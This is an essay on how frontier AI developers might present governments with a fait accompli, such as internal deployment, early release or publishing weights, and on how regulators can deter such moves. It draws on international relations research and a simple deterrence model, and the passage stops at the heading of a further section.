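# Fait accompli strategies by AI developers and how governance can deter them

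## What a fait accompli is and how an AI developer could carry one out

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited change that one party imposes without another's consent, hoping the other will accept it because undoing it would be worse than accepting it. Scholars of international relations use the idea mainly to explain how states take territory while avoiding a war over it. A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) could carry out a fait accompli by putting a powerful system into use before a government knows of it or can act. The government would then have to choose between living with the system and trying to reverse its deployment.

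*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) explains the idea with a robbery. An armed criminal meets a man holding his wallet. He can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. Altman classifies how states take territory in the same way. Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990, Germany got the Sudetenland by coercion in 1938, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his later book on the subject, the fait accompli is now the main form of conquest.

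The methods differ in how much they require from the victim. Brute force requires nothing, because the robber has killed him. The economist Schelling similarly wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a country with enough military force may not need to bargain. Coercion works only if the man hands over the wallet, so the outcome depends on his choice. Biddle (2020) makes this point central to *Coercion Theory*, her guide to these terms. A fait accompli requires only that the man do nothing. The robber who grabs the wallet can therefore get it without a believable threat, although Altman adds that such a threat helps him to keep it.

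The definition has three working parts: a limited gain, the lack of consent, and a shift in who has to make the next move.

A fait accompli must take only a limited gain, because it is a bet that the other side will accept the loss rather than fight. A man who would fight for his life may let a wallet go. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without provoking a major war, describes the aim as a loss too minor to be worth recovering. This limit is the hardest part of the idea to apply to AI. Launching a product a few months early is a limited gain, but building a system so capable that its owner could ignore the government would not be. A company that built one would be closer to a gunman who shoots his victim, because the government could no longer respond.

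For a developer, consent would usually be a licence, a permit or the result of a review. Acting without consent does not have to involve military force. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, cites a standard example, the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which he carried out in a single step and without threatening anyone.

A fait accompli also shifts the burden of response. Before the act, the party that wants a change (the challenger) has to ask, wait or fight for it. Afterwards, the party that preferred the status quo (the defender) has to start a confrontation to restore it. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling described the defender's position with a term from accident law, the "last clear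 chance", which belongs to the only party that can still avoid a collision. When both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the one that has left that chance to the other.

A government is much stronger than a company, and it makes the law. If it accepts a developer's fait accompli, it does so because customers have come to rely on the product, foreign competitors would gain from its withdrawal, or the case would spend years in court. These concerns may not hold a government back as reliably as the risk of war does in a dispute with another state.

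### The moves open to a developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Lawmakers needed a measurable criterion and chose computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which amends New York's RAISE Act, contains the same definition. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

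Such a company could present a government with an accomplished fact in at least five ways:

- It trains a model with more computing power, or to a higher level of capability, than a law or an agreement allows.
- It puts a new model to work inside the company without telling the government.
- It releases a model to the public before a review of that model has finished.
- It publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can download and keep them.
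- It builds a data centre, or the power plant to run one, before the authorities have issued the permits.

These are possibilities, and some of them assume rules that few places have. California and New York, for instance, don't limit how much compute a developer can use in training. A developer that exceeds 10²⁶ operations takes on a set of duties but may continue training.

Publishing a model's weights comes closest to a fait accompli that nobody can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, or a government can order it to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with published weights, stresses that no one can recall these models after release and that users can get around their built-in safeguards. According to *Salami Tactics*, a challenger would value irreversibility because retaliation can only punish when the defender has no realistic prospect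 of restoring the old situation. The drawback for the challenger is that everyone can see the publication at once.

By contrast, a developer can stop using a system internally at any time, but outsiders may not know that the use has begun. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first. They argue that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do part of their work is worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product. The leading developer can also use such a model to extend its lead. They think some systems may never be released outside the company.

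Whether a law covers internal use can depend on what it means by "deploy". Stix and colleagues read more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. California's legislators later ruled out that reading in their act by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public report that a developer must publish on each new model. The largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months by default, and a developer could do a lot of work between them. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies called for more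 examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for independent audits that companies cannot decline (ARI, 2026).

A developer could do any of this gradually through salami tactics, a series of small faits accomplis, each too minor to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s of getting his rivals to cut away their own party slice by slice. Schelling thought that a child must have invented the method. A child forbidden to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. No step is clearly different from what his parents have already let pass, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

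A series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, could work in the same way. California and New York both count later fine-tuning and other modifications towards their threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting its training into stages. But a developer must publish a new report on a changed model only if the change is substantial, and each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Large developers therefore have some influence over which changes require a report. The comparison with states is limited, because *Salami Tactics* treats the method as a product of lasting rivalry in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas a government usually wants its country's AI companies to succeed.

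### Preventing a move and undoing it

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, and Biddle distinguishes two forms. Deterrence by denial means convincing the other side that the attempt would fail. In deterrence by punishment, the other side may believe it could succeed but expects the consequences to be too severe. A government that controlled access to the chips needed for a large training run could deter by denial. One that could only fine a developer after a forbidden release would be relying on punishment, and the developer might decide that the release was worth the fine.

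Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is the use of threats to make someone do something, or stop or undo something already begun. For example, Biddle recounts that when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make them halt.

The distinction matters because a successful fait accompli turns a problem of deterrence into one of compellence, which Schelling considers harder for several reasons. Someone who deters can draw a line and wait, preferably forever, and the other side decides whether anything happens. Someone who compels has to move first, set a deadline and specify how much they want, whereas a deterrent demand is simply to do nothing. "Do not release this model without approval" is easy to understand, but "Withdraw it" leaves open which customers lose access, how soon, and what happens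 to the products that other firms have built on the model.

Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. That figure comes from states threatening other states. A government that can serve a court order on a company in its own territory should succeed more often. As a last resort, it can shut down the servers, which is brute force in Schelling's terms and doesn't require the company's cooperation. But even a shutdown would achieve little once copies of the weights were on machines around the world.

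### Lawful speed and uncertain intent

A developer can carry out a fait accompli legally by moving quickly where no rule exists, since a government might dislike a model's release and still find it hard to undo. In California, a developer may publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, and no official has to approve either. Just Security notes that the California and New York laws require disclosure but do not empower regulators to halt a deployment.

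Breaking or evading a rule is different from a lawful release. A developer would breach California's act if it released a new frontier model there without a report, or if it made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A large developer would also breach it by ignoring its own published safety framework, which the act obliges it to follow. Concealing how much computing power went into a model, so that it appears to fall below the threshold, would be evasion. The distinction affects how difficult it is to respond, as well as how much the developer is to blame. A government can enforce an existing law against a breach, but it may have to pass a new one before it can act against a lawful release, and the product would gain users in the meantime.

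The line is less clear at the federal level in the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer that ignored an expectation of approval today would be defying the government, whether or not it broke a law.

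Intent is harder to establish than legality. Strictly read, the definition of a fait accompli includes intent, since Altman's challenger acts in the hope that the other side will relent, and *Salami Tactics* requires a deliberate change. But outsiders cannot observe what a challenger hopes for, and the challenger has good reason to disguise it. Schelling describes states that test a commitment by trespassing a little and, if they meet resistance, pretend that the trespass was accidental or unauthorised. Real accidents also happen, and to the other state they look the same as deliberate trespasses.

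It is also hard to tell whether a company intends a fait accompli, because competition alone can explain most of what companies do. A developer that keeps its best model in-house to speed up its research may be thinking only of its competitors. Even if it didn't plan to surprise the government, the government is in the same position as if it had. It therefore makes more sense to identify a fait accompli by its effect on the government's choices than by the developer's motive, which is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

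Some public evidence suggests that AI developers are not planning to outrun regulators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. It is debatable how strong this evidence is, because a company can sincerely want limits that bind all its competitors and still see no reason to slow down alone before those limits are in place.

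## When acting first pays: a simple model of developer and regulator

A fait accompli is a risky way to get something that bargaining might provide safely. In *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), the political scientist Ahmer Tarar examined why a state would choose one. In his formal model, a dissatisfied state can either negotiate over a disputed good or seize part of it. Seizing a share leaves that state worse off than getting the same share through a deal, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives it roughly what it could have taken. Tarar gives two reasons why they may not reach one.

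The defender may overestimate how costly the move would be for the challenger. It then has little reason to offer much, and a challenger whose cost is low does better by seizing. There may also be a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot make a believable promise about what it will do later. In Jackson's summary, the challenger doesn't believe that the defender will refrain from military preparations that would block the move or make it more costly. The defender can use the time spent negotiating to prepare.

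Both problems could arise between a developer and a regulator. Officials may overestimate how much a company fears a fine or a court case. The company may expect that applying for approval would alert officials to a system they didn't know about and give them months to draft an order against it. Officials could promise not to use the time that way, but the company would have little reason to believe them.

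### The developer's choice

The following two-step model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer decides whether to deploy a system without permission, and a regulator then decides whether to undo the deployment. Four quantities matter to the developer:

- G is its gain if the deployment stands.
- L is its loss if the regulator reverses the deployment.
- W is the value of asking permission and waiting for the answer.
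- q is the probability of reversal.

The developer acts first if its expected payoff from doing so is greater than W:

(1 − q)G − qL > W

Solving for q gives the highest chance of reversal that the developer will tolerate:

q < (G − W) / (G + L)

With G = 100, L = 20 and W = 40, the threshold is 60/120, or 0.5, so the developer acts first if it thinks the chance of reversal is below one half. Raising L to 80 lowers the threshold to 0.33. Leaving L at 20 and raising W to 70 lowers it to 0.25. To reach 0.25 through the penalty alone, the regulator would have to raise L to 140, seven times its original level. Quick lawful approval can therefore deter more than a much larger penalty, because the developer discounts the penalty by the chance of escaping it.

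A regulator can approve applications faster without becoming more lenient. Suppose it approves 80 percent of applications, and a delayed release is worth 50 to the developer. W is then 0.8 × 50, or 40. If a faster review makes an approved release worth 87.5, W rises to 70, even though the regulator still rejects one application in five.

A penalty deters more if the developer pays it whether or not the regulator reverses the deployment. L applies only after a reversal. A fine of 20 that the developer pays in either case would lower the original threshold to 0.33, as much as adding 60 to L. Penalties that depend on reversal become very weak when reversal is unlikely. If q is 0.1, L has to exceed 500 before the developer prefers to ask. Similarly, in the model in *Salami Tactics*, a state may go ahead even when it is sure that its rival will retaliate, if the retaliation probably won't reverse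 the gain and the gain is large enough to outweigh the punishment.

Tarar's two explanations fit this model. Suppose the regulator believes that L is 80 and has set q at 0.4. It expects the developer to ask, because 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.33. If L is really 20, the threshold is 0.5 and the developer acts. The commitment problem lowers W instead. If the developer fears that the regulator will use the review to prepare a ban, asking may be worth only 20 to it, and the threshold rises to 0.67.

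### The regulator's choice

After the deployment, the regulator compares H, the harm that a reversal would prevent, with the cost of reversing. That cost grows as customers come to depend on the system and other firms build products on it. In the illustration, it is

R(t) = 10 + 5t

where t is the number of months since deployment. If H is 50, the regulator reverses only before month 8, when the cost reaches 50.

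Now suppose officials detect the deployment in month 3 and need six months to investigate, hear the company and issue an order. They are ready in month 9, when reversal costs 55, so they accept the deployment. If they detect it in month 1 instead, with the same harm and the same law, they are ready in month 7, when reversal costs 45, and they reverse it.

This also shows where the developer's q comes from. With six months of procedure and a limit of eight, reversal happens only if officials detect the deployment before month 2. A developer that knows the other numbers but not the date of detection will treat q as the chance of detection in those first two months. With the original values, that chance must be better than even to deter the developer. If W is 70, a chance above one in four is enough, so faster approvals can partly make up for slow detection.

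Research on secret military programmes supports the emphasis on detection. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that invest in new military power. If the investment is fully transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it. If it stays undetected, the state may be tempted to present the new balance of power as a fait accompli, and rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that if officials cannot see what is being developed, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. It recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and legal protection for employees who report problems.

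The illustration so far assumes that a reversal works, but the model in *Salami Tactics* allows for failure. In that model, the rival accepts a fait accompli when r > v(i + x), where r is the cost of retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation restores the old situation, i is the influence already lost, and x is the further loss the rival expects if it gives way.

Both additions change how long reversal remains worthwhile for the regulator. If a reversal has only an 80 percent chance of working, the harm the regulator can expect to prevent falls from 50 to 40, and the limit moves from month 8 to month 6. If the chance is below 20 percent, as is roughly the case once a developer has published a model's weights, a reversal isn't worth attempting even on the first day. If the regulator instead expects acceptance to invite more unapproved releases, and counts that as another 10 of harm, the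 limit moves to month 10. A developer therefore benefits from seeming to want nothing beyond the current release. *Salami Tactics* observes that states have a strong incentive to describe their ambitions as limited.

### Which term each policy tool changes

The main tools work on different parts of the calculation:

| Policy tool | Term it changes | Result in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty on reversal | L | From 20 to 80: threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33 |
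| Faster review of applications | W | From 40 to 70: threshold falls to 0.25 |
| Barring unapproved systems from public contracts | G | From 100 to 70: threshold falls to 0.33 |
| Disclosure mandate | Date of detection | From month 3 to month 1: acceptance becomes reversal |
| Tripwire with a prepared response | Length of procedure | From six months to four: officials are ready in month 7 and reverse |
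| Plans for moving customers to another system | Growth of R(t) | From 5 a month to 4: limit moves from month 8 to month 10 |
| Standstill rule | Date of the regulator's decision, and W | Decision comes before anyone relies on the system, but asking takes longer |

The tools that speed up detection or procedure, or slow the growth of R(t), deter by raising q, but only if the developer knows about them. Secret preparations may help a regulator reverse a deployment without discouraging anyone from attempting one.

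If a developer obeys a standstill rule, the regulator decides before reversal becomes expensive. But a long waiting period also makes asking less attractive. If it lowers W from 40 to 25, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so the government needs a greater chance of catching and reversing a violation. The case for a waiting period is strongest where breaches are easy to see.

### When the balance of power is changing

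Tarar's model holds the balance of power fixed, while Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020) lets it change. A rising state and a declining state share a disputed territory, and the rising state's chance of winning a war grows by the same amount each round. The declining state moves first and either attacks or offers a share. The rising state can then accept the offer, attack, or seize a share at a cost α, which is lower than its cost of going to war. After a seizure, the declining state must accept or fight.

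At the end of the shift, again with invented numbers, the rising state would win a war with probability 0.6. War would reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.15 of the territory's value and the declining state's by 0.1, and a seizure would reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.05. The rising state could seize up to 0.7 of the territory before the declining state preferred to fight. The declining state anticipates this and offers 0.65, which gives the rising state the same payoff as seizing 0.7. If war were the only alternative to a deal, an offer of 0.45 would be enough. The possibility of a seizure therefore leads the declining state to give up an additional fifth of the territory, even though no seizure occurs.

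Because these concessions are larger, the declining state has more reason to attack early, while it is still strong. Hastey shows that preventive war can occur under a wider range of conditions when a fait accompli is possible, and that a higher α makes a peaceful shift more likely. He applies the model to China's maritime disputes. China grew more powerful relative to its neighbours in both the South and East China Seas, but it seized disputed features and built artificial islands only in the South China Sea, where he argues that doing so was easier.

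A state whose power is growing quickly has a reason to wait, because it can take more later. It therefore makes modest demands early in the shift in power and large ones towards the end. If this carries over to companies, a developer's early restraint is weak evidence of what it will do once its position is stronger.

In Hastey's model, a declining state with full information either makes the right offer or goes to war, so no fait accompli takes place. Seizures occur when only the rising state knows α, which fits Tarar's explanation that faits accomplis result from misjudgement. The declining state can learn from the rising state's behaviour, since each round without a seizure suggests a higher α. But the rising state can bluff. A state with a high α may seize something at a loss to look determined and win concessions later, while one with a low α may hold back to avoid provoking an attack.

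Hastey also concludes that there will be no fait accompli without a shift in power. This is hard to reconcile with Tarar's model, in which states carry them out under a fixed balance of power. Hastey allows that a change in some other quantity could have the same effect, and that weaker claim seems safer. For a developer, the relevant change might be a new dependence on its products or a fall in the cost of deploying them. The comparison with states is only loose, because a regulator and a company are not dividing territory and neither can settle the matter by war.

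As a technology spreads, a regulator may also stop wanting to carry out the policy it announced. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem with an AI firm that can scale a technology up but never back down. The firm and the regulator learn whether the technology is dangerous partly from scaling it and partly from waiting. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit avoids the problem. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Among the policies with the best worst-case result for society, this is the only one the regulator will always still want to follow, so it doesn't depend on an earlier promise.

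The result is more about the regulator's willingness to act than its ability. In the model, the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so no firm would attempt a fait accompli. A real speed limit would still need detection and a believable penalty.

### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration has only one developer. When there are several, a company that waits for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't, which lowers W. A rule that binds all of them can raise W without making the review faster, because competitors have to wait too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two parties who both invest in producing one technology. It finds that some regulation harms both parties, while other regulation works as a commitment device that leaves both better off and makes the technology safer.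 The two parties are more like partners than competitors, but the result still shows that companies can have a selfish reason to want a binding rule.

Competition with rival states can make a government reluctant to reverse any deployment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the belief that states should put off regulation until they have won the race for advanced AI. It argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. A government can act on these premises even if they are false. If fear of a foreign rival adds 30 to the cost of reversal, the limit in the illustration falls from month 8 to month 2. A six-month procedure is then too slow even if officials detect the deployment on the first day.

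The value of H is also open to dispute. *The Closing Window* notes that a model's results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, are difficult to translate into a level of risk. If officials' estimates of the harm range from 30 to 70, the last month for reversal ranges from month 4 to month 12. The developer probably knows most about its system and has an interest in officials accepting the lowest estimate. Even if it eventually loses the argument, reversal becomes more expensive while the argument continues.

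A release can also change which rule a regulator prefers. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a regulator that ranks market rules by the outcomes they would produce, given the AI models available. Adding another AI model can change that ranking and redistribute the gains, even if nobody uses the new model. The illustration treats H and R(t) as given, but a developer might influence both through what it releases and when.

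Reversal may also leave the company with some of its gains. A company that has used an unapproved system for seven months keeps the research it did with that system. If that research leaves the company 30 better off even after a reversal, L is −30 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

*Salami Tactics* predicts that defenders will lack the will to retaliate after the fact, except where leaders value their broader reputation over the material interests at stake. A regulator that expects to face the same companies again might reverse a deployment at a loss to discourage the next one. If that reputation is worth 10, the regulator that was ready only in month 9 would act, because the benefit would be 60 and the cost 55.

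## What territorial seizures show about success, escalation and reversal

The most systematic evidence on how often faits accomplis succeed comes from disputes over land. Altman built a dataset of land grabs, military deployments that seize disputed territory with the aim of keeping it, and compared them with coerced cessions, in which a state gave up territory because another threatened it. A manuscript of his article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) lists 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions from 1918 to 2015. The published version extends to 2016 and lists 112 land grabs, according to a summary on the political science website Poliscidata. The detailed figures below come from the manuscript.

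Of the 105 land grabs, 77 were initial and 28 were retaliatory. Of the 77 initial ones, 28 (36 percent) led to war. The state that had seized the territory still held it when the dispute ended in 52 of the 105 cases, or about half.

The figure of 52 in 105 counts recaptures as separate land grabs, so it isn't quite the success rate of a first move. If one state seizes a valley and its neighbour later takes it back, the data contain two land grabs and at most one lasting gain. The totals also don't show how many gains were lost in the wars.

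States gained territory almost nine times as often by seizing it as by making threats. This comparison counts only successes, so we can't infer from it how often threats failed. A state may also concede land before anyone openly threatens it, as the declining state does in Hastey's model, and such a concession would probably appear in neither count.

### Smaller targets and personal motives

Attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained common. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) describes a change in the order of events. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then occupied a large area. Challengers now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, because these are less likely to provoke one. (Altman has also studied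 how challengers work around a defender's red lines.)

He concludes that the risk of war is the main constraint on states, and finds little evidence that a norm against taking territory has held them back. If he is right, a prohibition offers weak protection when a challenger can break it without much risk.

Seized land often has little value in itself. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither its material worth nor its ethnic ties can explain most escalations since 1945. They think states more often take territory "to be seen seizing it", and they trace many attempts to military officers who wanted promotion or political office. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* presents a related formal model, in which a government under pressure from its opposition may risk a land grab to improve its position at home.

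Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. It counts conquest attempts in general, so the rise from 112 doesn't mean 63 more land grabs took place. According to the Dickey Center, he finds that many seizures had to do with image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions, and that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945.

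These motives make a challenger harder to predict. If the challenger stands to gain prestige or advance someone's career, the defender will underestimate that gain and may leave something unguarded because it seems too trivial to take.

### Crimea: a gain that sanctions did not reverse

*Salami Tactics* identifies five conditions that favour a challenger: retaliation would greatly harm the defender, the change would be hard to reverse, the move itself requires little from the challenger, the defender has little fear of further moves, and the challenger expects the first gain to lead to others. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is one of the article's two main cases.

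In February 2014, protests in Ukraine brought down President Viktor Yanukovych, whom Russia had supported. Soldiers in unmarked uniforms then set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of the country and quickly took over the parliament, the airports and the military bases. Ukraine's interim government told its personnel not to resist. It had no American military support, and it feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia a pretext for a wider invasion. President Vladimir Putin said that local self-defence groups had carried out the seizures and might have bought their uniforms in shops. He admitted only later that Russian servicemen had backed them.

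Russia also gave foreign governments reasons to hold back. Putin said he was protecting Crimea's Russians and cited a referendum in which officials reported 97 percent support on a turnout of 83 percent. The ballot had no option for keeping things as they were, and figures that Putin's own Human Rights Council released by mistake put support at 50 to 60 percent and turnout at 30 percent. Few observers believed these legal arguments, but Russia's nuclear weapons still made a military response very dangerous. President Obama ruled one out, saying, "We don't need a war."

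The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions instead. Russia's prime minister said these had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. *Salami Tactics* argues that Putin probably expected sanctions but thought they would do less damage, because the price of oil had not yet fallen. He went ahead because they were unlikely to return Crimea to Ukraine. Russia kept Crimea despite the sanctions. Putin also secured the naval base at Sevastopol and halted Ukraine's progress towards NATO, and his approval rating rose by about 20 points to more than 80 percent.

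Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 succeeded only in the narrow sense that Russia took the territory without having to fight for it. Anyone who accepted the loss in the hope that Russia would stop there was wrong, because it soon incited a separatist war in eastern Ukraine and in 2022 invaded the whole country.

The article's other case, the American annexation of Florida, shows that a challenger can succeed without nuclear weapons. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in Spanish West Florida. Rebels captured the fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison announced the annexation of the area. American forces took Mobile without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized all but one of the remaining Spanish forts, and the government publicly rebuked him. Spain's empire was collapsing and it could not sustain a war. It gave up Florida in 1819 in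 return for a firm border with Spanish Mexico, but six years later the United States was asking Mexico, by then independent, to move that border.

*Salami Tactics* chose both cases because they fit its model closely. They show how the five conditions can work together, but not whether a challenger fails when one is missing.

### The Falklands: an easy capture and a wrong forecast

Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982 with as little difficulty as Russia had in Crimea. The British garrison was small, and Britain could not reinforce it in time. The islands were thinly populated and thousands of miles from Britain, so they resembled the low-risk targets that Altman describes. The seizure still led to a war, which Argentina lost.

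In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a National Institute for Defense Studies (Japan) study of compellence as a response to faits accomplis, Onishi (2023) reconstructs what Argentina's military government expected when it seized the Falklands. It thought Britain had more important concerns than distant islands, and it knew Thatcher's government was cutting the navy to save money. It also expected the United States to stay neutral, because Argentina mattered to American policy in Latin America. It was so confident that it had made no plans to defend the islands against a British return.

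Argentina's government had originally planned a more limited operation, in which its troops would land, expel the garrison and the British officials, and leave. Argentina would then hand the islands to an international administration and negotiate a settlement that recognised its sovereignty and the islanders' interests. But the landing set off celebrations across Argentina, and the head of the unpopular government responded by declaring that Argentina would never leave. After that, a compromise could have brought the government down.

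The United States told Argentina several times that Britain was preparing to fight, that the United States would side with Britain, and that Argentina would lose, but the Argentine government did not change its mind. Argentina had more ground troops on the islands, and once the fighting started it overestimated the damage it was doing to the British. Its leaders were still ordering resistance when the commanders on the islands persuaded them that surrender was the only option.

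In both Crimea and the Falklands, the challenger took the territory quickly and became more popular at home, but the defenders differed in what they could do next. Britain had a fleet that could retake the islands, and it was fighting a weaker state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine faced a much stronger neighbour, and its most powerful supporter had ruled out force.

### Threats to undo a fait accompli

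Before the fighting, Britain had demanded that Argentina withdraw and sent a task force to support the demand. Onishi investigated how often threats of this kind work. From an existing dataset of 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001, he examined the 104 that came after the Second World War. Ten of them were meant to reverse a change that another state had already completed and apparently wanted to keep, excluding the seizure of hostages or ships. Some of the ten did not concern the ownership of land, such as the threats over Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal and Syria's deployment of anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon.

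Only one of the ten threats succeeded. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and got the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from the island. But in return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and withdrew its own missiles from Turkey. Of all the postwar threats in the dataset, 33.3 percent succeeded.

With only ten cases, there would be about a 10 percent chance of seeing at most one success even if each threat had the usual one-in-three chance of working. The study therefore makes it plausible that faits accomplis are unusually hard to reverse by threat, but it can't establish how much harder they are.

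In six of the nine cases where the threat failed, the defender later restored the old situation by force, as Britain did in the Falklands. Including Cuba, seven of the ten gains were reversed, compared with about half in Altman's data. This is probably because Onishi's cases include only defenders that cared enough to make a military threat. A defender that cares less may protest and do nothing more.

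Onishi found three reasons for the failures. In five cases, the challenger believed the defender would not use force. In seven, it believed it could match the defender in a fight. Every failure involved at least one of these beliefs. In two cases, Suez and the Falklands, the move had also become so popular that the government could hardly reverse it.

In at least five of the nine failures, the challenger had formed its optimistic view before it acted. If it had expected to lose, it probably would not have acted. Defenders therefore tend to face challengers that have already considered a threat and dismissed it. Onishi adds that a challenger confident of its military strength is unlikely to change its mind until fighting has tested that strength.

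Nasser made a forecast of this kind before he nationalised the Suez Canal. He thought Britain was most likely to attack straight away, when it didn't have enough forces nearby, and that world opinion would move in Egypt's favour over time. When Britain and France issued an ultimatum, he took it for a bluff, and he was astonished when they attacked. But delay did help him, as he had predicted. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed Britain and France to stop, and Egypt kept the canal.

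The same selection could happen among companies. A developer that releases a model in defiance of a clear rule probably expects the regulator not to act, or expects to win in court, so it would learn nothing new from a letter repeating the rule. The developer would have more reason to reconsider if the regulator obtained a court order or cut it off from a large customer.

### How far the evidence carries over

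Altman's data cover disputed territory, so they leave out land that a state took without anyone contesting it. Those cases would be the most complete successes, and omitting them makes lasting gains look rarer than they are. The undercount could be larger for AI, because if a company used a new model internally for a year without anyone noticing, there would be no dispute to alert researchers to the case.

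The data also leave out attempts that never happened. Suppose ten states consider a land grab, and five have a 70 percent chance of keeping the territory while five have a 30 percent chance. If all ten try, about half succeed. If stronger defences then discourage the five with poor prospects, the success rate rises to 70 percent, even though the expected number of successes falls from 5 to 3.5. A high success rate can therefore be a sign that deterrence is stopping everyone except the challengers with the best chances, so a government can't use Altman's figure of about one half to judge how well its own deterrence works.

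A territorial fait accompli can also be reversed more completely than a technological one. Only one army can control a town, so a defender that drives that army out has the town back. A government that orders a company to withdraw a model cannot take back what the company learned from it or any weights the company has published.

Population may even have the opposite effect for a technology company. Challengers look for empty land because seizing an inhabited place is more likely to cause a war, whereas a company would normally prefer to have as many users as possible before a regulator acts. Crimea lies somewhere in between. *Salami Tactics* notes that sympathetic residents can make a seizure easier. States' tendency to accept small seizures therefore doesn't show that small technology launches are the dangerous kind.

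Initial land grabs led to war in 36 percent of cases, an outcome that also has no direct equivalent in a dispute between a government and a domestic company. A lawsuit or a ban would be a much milder escalation, which should make governments more willing to respond. Checking whether they are would require looking at the history of companies.

### Conditions to check in other fields

The rates from territorial disputes are a poor guide to how often a company would succeed, but the conditions behind them are more general. Researchers can check at least six of them in cases that have nothing to do with land:

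- The challenger finishes before the defender can respond. Russia controlled Crimea's main sites before Ukraine could organise a defence. For a company, the comparison is between the time from the first visible step to wide use and the time a regulator took to issue an enforceable order.
- The defender has more to lose from a confrontation than from the change. What it gave up to reverse similar changes in the past is better evidence than what it says about the present one.
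- The old situation is hard to restore. A legal power to reverse the change isn't enough, so the test is whether anyone has used that power successfully and what it cost.
- The challenger can hold on under pressure. Argentina could capture the islands but not defend them. A company needs enough money, and enough customers who stay with it, to last through a long dispute.
- A third party restrains the defender. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at Suez. With a company, it might be a court, an allied government or another department of the same government.
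- The defender believes that the challenger will stop. Spain accepted a border that the Americans soon wanted to move, so it is worth checking what a challenger did after earlier concessions.

A fair test of fait accompli strategies needs cases that turned out badly for the challenger as well as the famous successes. It should include companies that asked for permission and waited, and companies whose launches a regulator reversed. Researchers should also decide in advance when to judge the outcome, because an early success can be reversed. Argentina had complete control of the Falklands in April 1982 but had lost them by mid-June.

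## When agents act first and their own government must decide

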